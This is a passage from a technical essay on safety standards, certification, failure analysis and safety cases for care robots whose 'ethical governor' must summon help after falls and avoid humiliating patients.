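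ISO's draft for service robots ranks protective measures in a useful order, starting with designing the hazard out, then adding safeguards, then giving users information. If the hazard is humiliation, designers would first try to remove a rule that makes the robot correct patients, then try to soften its wording, and only then rely on a warning in the manual.

IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The team asks the people affected what they value, turns those values into requirements and traces each requirement through to the design. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. A governor could score well because its rules are explicit. If a patient asked why the robot had spoken, it could answer that his voice had been 12 decibels above his average for four seconds.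 But if the robot's remark humiliated him, a clear explanation would not make it appropriate.

### Certificates, guidance and the gap between them

| Standard | How a company shows conformity | What conformity leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482; IEC 60601-1 and its rehabilitation and surgical parts | Product tests and outside certification | Whether the governor's rules suit the patients |
| IEC 61508, ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 | Assessment of each safety function | Whether it is the right function clinically |
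| ISO 14971, IEC 62304, IEC 62366-1 | Inspection of the process and its records | Whether the maker chose suitable criteria |
| IEEE 7000 | Evidence that the team followed the process | Whether the resulting robot treats people well |
| IEEE 7001 | A transparency level for each group | Whether the robot should have acted |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1, ISO/TS 24971-2, BS 8611 | Guidance only | Any pass mark |

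Certification is already available for some of these standards. SGS (2026), a testing company, offers ISO 13482 certification for service robots, including those used in health care and elderly care. IECEE's *IEC 80601-2-78:2019/AMD1:2024* (2024) lists the amendment to the rehabilitation standard as part of an international certification system. But nobody can claim compliance with the earlier edition of BS 8611, because it offers guidance and is not a specification, according to its foreword as described in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*. The 2023 edition is also a guide, so buyers should be suspicious of a robot advertised as "BS 8611 certified".

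Neither kind of standard fully covers humiliation. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment, and the Johner Institute notes that the harms are usually impairments of the body's structure or function. Humiliation that doesn't damage a patient's health may be left out of the risk assessment. If it is included, it will probably be rated at the bottom of the severity scale, alongside temporary discomfort. A company following BS 8611 would identify the hazard, but the standard doesn't limit how often a robot may humiliate someone.

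ISO 14971 makes this imbalance worse by including improvements in quality of life in its definition of benefit. The maker of a mediating robot could therefore count a better relationship between patient and caregiver as a benefit without counting the patient's embarrassment as a harm. A fair assessment would include effects on the relationship in both the benefits and the harms, or in neither.

### Whether the governor can count as a safety function

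A company may want to credit the governor as a safety function, which means subtracting the risk that the governor removes. If the governor gets help for nine out of ten people who fall, the company could claim that it removes nine-tenths of the risk from lying on the floor without help. The rules on falls and dangerous drugs are candidates for this credit, but a rule against foul language is not, because it removes little or no physical risk.

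IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 requires it to fail in fewer than 1 in 10 cases, and SIL 2 in fewer than 1 in 100. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The hypothetical ALMI robot in the section on model checking failed to call help for 14.5% of the people who wanted it, so it would not reach SIL 1.

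Testing can show whether a function's failure rate is in the right range. The 95% upper bound on that rate drops below 10% after 29 staged falls without a failure, and below 1% after 299. These tests would not be enough to earn the SIL, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and develop the function. Its targets mainly concern broken parts and design faults, but a fall detector can miss someone even when all its parts work, for instance if the person is under a blanket. A separate specification for sensors that protect people, IEC/TS 62998-1, is more relevant to this problem, and ISO's draft for service robots cites it.

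The governor usually depends on the same sensors, computer and battery as the robot it governs, so a single fault can cause an accident and disable the protection against it. For example, if the camera freezes, the robot may knock the user over, and the governor won't register the fall. The company can't credit the governor with reducing the risk from that fault, however reliable it is the rest of the time.

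A separate floor sensor would help, but only to the extent that it really is separate. In a hypothetical home, the camera and the floor sensor each miss 5% of falls. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.05² = 0.25% of falls, or 1 in 400. But suppose that a fifth of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as a Wi-Fi failure that stops either from calling for help. The joint failure rate is then about

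0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 1.16%,

or 1 in 86. Most of that comes from the Wi-Fi, so a better camera would make little difference. Giving the floor sensor its own mobile connection would help much more.

Two systems on separate hardware can still make the same mistakes. Similar speech recognisers will probably both be unreliable for a patient with a soft voice, even if each has its own microphone. If the same team wrote the rules for both systems, both sets of rules may omit the same exception.

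For now, the sensible choice is to base the risk calculation on a simple, separate alarm and treat the governor as additional protection outside that calculation. The alarm must work automatically, because an unconscious person can't press a pendant button.

### Fallback and staff override

An intervening governor gives no sign when it breaks down, so it needs a fallback outside the robot. For example, the robot could send a signal to the nurses' station every minute, and the station could alert staff after three missing signals. This would work even if the robot's battery died.

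The fallback can also cause needless alerts. If each robot in a care home loses its connection once a week, 30 robots will produce about four alerts a day, and staff may start to ignore them. The home should count these alerts during the silent trial.

Staff must also be able to override the robot. In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning, ISO (2026) calls human oversight critical for the safe use of devices that can choose and carry out treatment with little user action. Calinescu and colleagues' run-time guardrails would allow temporary overrides when circumstances change. For example, a physiotherapist who wants a patient to do floor exercises could switch off the fall rule for half an hour. Someone will eventually forget to switch it back on, so the override should expire automatically, and the robot should clearly show that the rule is off until then.

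Staff may press the emergency stop after a robot has knocked someone over, so the stop should cut power to the wheels and arm but leave the microphones and phone connection running. Otherwise, it will disable the robot's call for help. The robot should also record every override, because frequent overrides of one rule are good evidence that the rule or its threshold is wrong.

An override protects patients only when someone is there to use it, so a company can't rely on it to reduce risk for a person who lives alone.

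### A safety case for summoning help

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The manufacturer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. England's DCB0129 standard already requires a clinical safety case for health software, and the FDA has asked for similar documents for infusion pumps.

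One claim for the ALMI robot might be that it summons help in time for an unresponsive person on the floor. The hazard is that the person lies there without help and their condition worsens. The requirement has to define "in time". The revised rule, R3′, allows four minutes from the moment the robot registers the fall. If the robot is in the kitchen and takes three minutes to find the person, it could call seven minutes after the fall and still comply. A better requirement is that someone answers the call within four minutes of the fall.

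The team can then divide up the time. For example, it might allow 60 seconds for the robot to detect the fall, 60 for it to ask whether the person is all right and wait for a reply, 30 to connect the call and 60 for someone to answer. That adds up to 210 seconds, which leaves 30 of the 240 to spare.

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes is soon enough | Judgement of emergency clinicians | Help sets out as soon as someone answers | A person whose heart has stopped needs help sooner |
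| The rules require the call | Logical analysis of the whole rule set | The robot runs the wording that the team checked | The person may refuse help and then lose consciousness |
| The design leaves enough time | Model checking of the repaired design | The code matches the model | The robot may take longer than expected to interpret a reply |
| The software copes with faults | Simulated runs with failed calls and frozen sensors | The injected faults resemble real ones | Several faults may occur together |
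| The robot recognises the situation | Staged falls with actors, plus a silent trial | Actors lie and sound like real patients | Furniture may hide the person, or a television may sound like a reply |
| Someone answers | Practice calls at different times of day and night | Staffing stays the same | The network may fail |

R3′ does not resolve the doubt about refusal, which is serious enough to defeat the claim as worded. The team could narrow the claim to people who are already unresponsive when the robot registers the fall, but that would leave out people who urgently need help. Changing the rule so that the robot keeps checking would be better. Calinescu and colleagues identify a related engineering problem: consent may last for days or weeks, while sensors update many times a second, so designers have to decide how often to refresh each reading.

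Several good results can also combine into a mediocre one. If the robot detects 95% of falls, correctly recognises 98% of those people as unresponsive and gets an answer to 99% of its calls, it summons help for

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 92%

of them. About 1 person in 13 gets no help. The true figure could be better or worse because the errors may be related. A dark room, for instance, makes it harder both to detect a fall and to tell whether the person is moving.

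The team should also test the whole sequence, from the fall to the answered call. Sixty staged falls without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate just below 5%, for falls like the staged ones. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what other protection the person has. It might be acceptable for someone with a reliable floor alarm, but it probably isn't for someone who lives alone and relies on the robot.

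### A safety case against humiliation

The claim "The robot does not humiliate the patient" is much harder to support. The hazard is easy to describe: the robot corrects the patient in front of his caregiver, or draws attention to a symptom such as a quiet voice. The requirement is hard to define because humiliation has no equivalent of the four-minute limit. It is impossible to demonstrate that the robot never humiliates anyone, and no standard specifies an acceptable rate.

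The team could use an observable proxy, such as "the robot never comments on the patient's manners when someone else is in the room". Logical analysis could check whether the rules guarantee this, and model checking could check whether the design does. But the robot could satisfy the proxy and still humiliate a soft-spoken patient by asking him whether he feels bad. Adding more proxies would cover more situations but wouldn't show that the list is complete.

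Simulated scenarios add little. They can count how often the robot speaks and what it says, but a simulated patient can't report feeling ashamed.

The evidence from people so far, mainly their reactions to the 2017 videos, counts against the claim. Briggs and colleagues got a more favourable result, but their robot wasn't correcting anyone.

Researchers could ask trial patients directly whether they felt humiliated, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Someone who has just been humiliated may not want to discuss it, and researchers can tell little from a masked face. If 60 patients use the robot and none reports humiliation, the upper bound on the rate of reported humiliation is just under 5%. If a third of humiliated patients keep quiet, the bound on the true rate rises to about 7%. Researchers would have to guess the proportion who keep quiet, whereas they can watch a recording of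 a staged fall and see whether the robot called.

ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to decide whether 7% is acceptable, and the manufacturer has an interest in a generous limit. Patients should help set the limit before the trial. They may reasonably want separate limits for different rules, since a person might accept some embarrassment if the rule prevents them from taking the wrong drug, but not if it only prevents swearing.

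Changing the robot would strengthen this branch of the safety case more than collecting more evidence would. If the designers removed the rules on yelling, foul language, interrupting, quietness and leaving, they could support the narrower claim that the robot does not correct the patient's manners. Engineers could verify this from the rules and the list of spoken lines. The remaining safety warnings could still embarrass someone, and the safety case should include that risk and the reason for keeping the warnings.

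### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their case and overlook evidence against it. She recommended trying instead to show that the system is unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases can accept much of this. A team can record the doubts about each claim, as in the table above, and pay an independent reviewer to look for more. It can also set the acceptance criteria before testing. ISO's draft guidance on machine learning recommends this for devices, so that test results don't influence the criteria. The same precaution makes sense for hand-written rules, because a company that sees its governor miss 8% of falls may otherwise be tempted to set the limit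 at 10%.

A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them short and easy to understand, having the people who operate the equipment help write them, and renaming them "risk cases". For a care robot, this would mean a document that a ward manager can read and challenge.

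There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and it would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare and organisations that write safety cases differ from others in many ways. The more modest argument for using one here is that no existing standard specifies how to test an ethical governor, so the company has to explain why its evidence is sufficient, and a structured explanation is easier to criticise than a folder of test reports. The exercise above is a small example, since working through the claim about unresponsive people revealed that R3′ starts its clock too late.

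Traditional safety cases have also concentrated on physical harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader kind that covers safety alongside ethical issues such as privacy and equity, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Although this approach would not supply the missing limit on humiliation, it would put the claims about help and humiliation in the same document, where a reviewer could see that a louder warning strengthens the first and weakens the second.

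A team also needs to be willing to cancel the project. In their 2026 process for putting norms into practice, Calinescu and colleagues treat cancellation as a valid and even positive result when stakeholders can't agree on the rules or the robot can't carry them out. Companies will find cancelling difficult after years of development, but they can make it easier by deciding early which failures would lead them to drop a single rule and which would end the project. If a company couldn't show that the yelling rule spares patients' dignity, it would have reason to drop that rule. If the robot were a lone patient's only fall alarm and couldn't reliably tell whether someone was conscious, the company should not sell it for that use.
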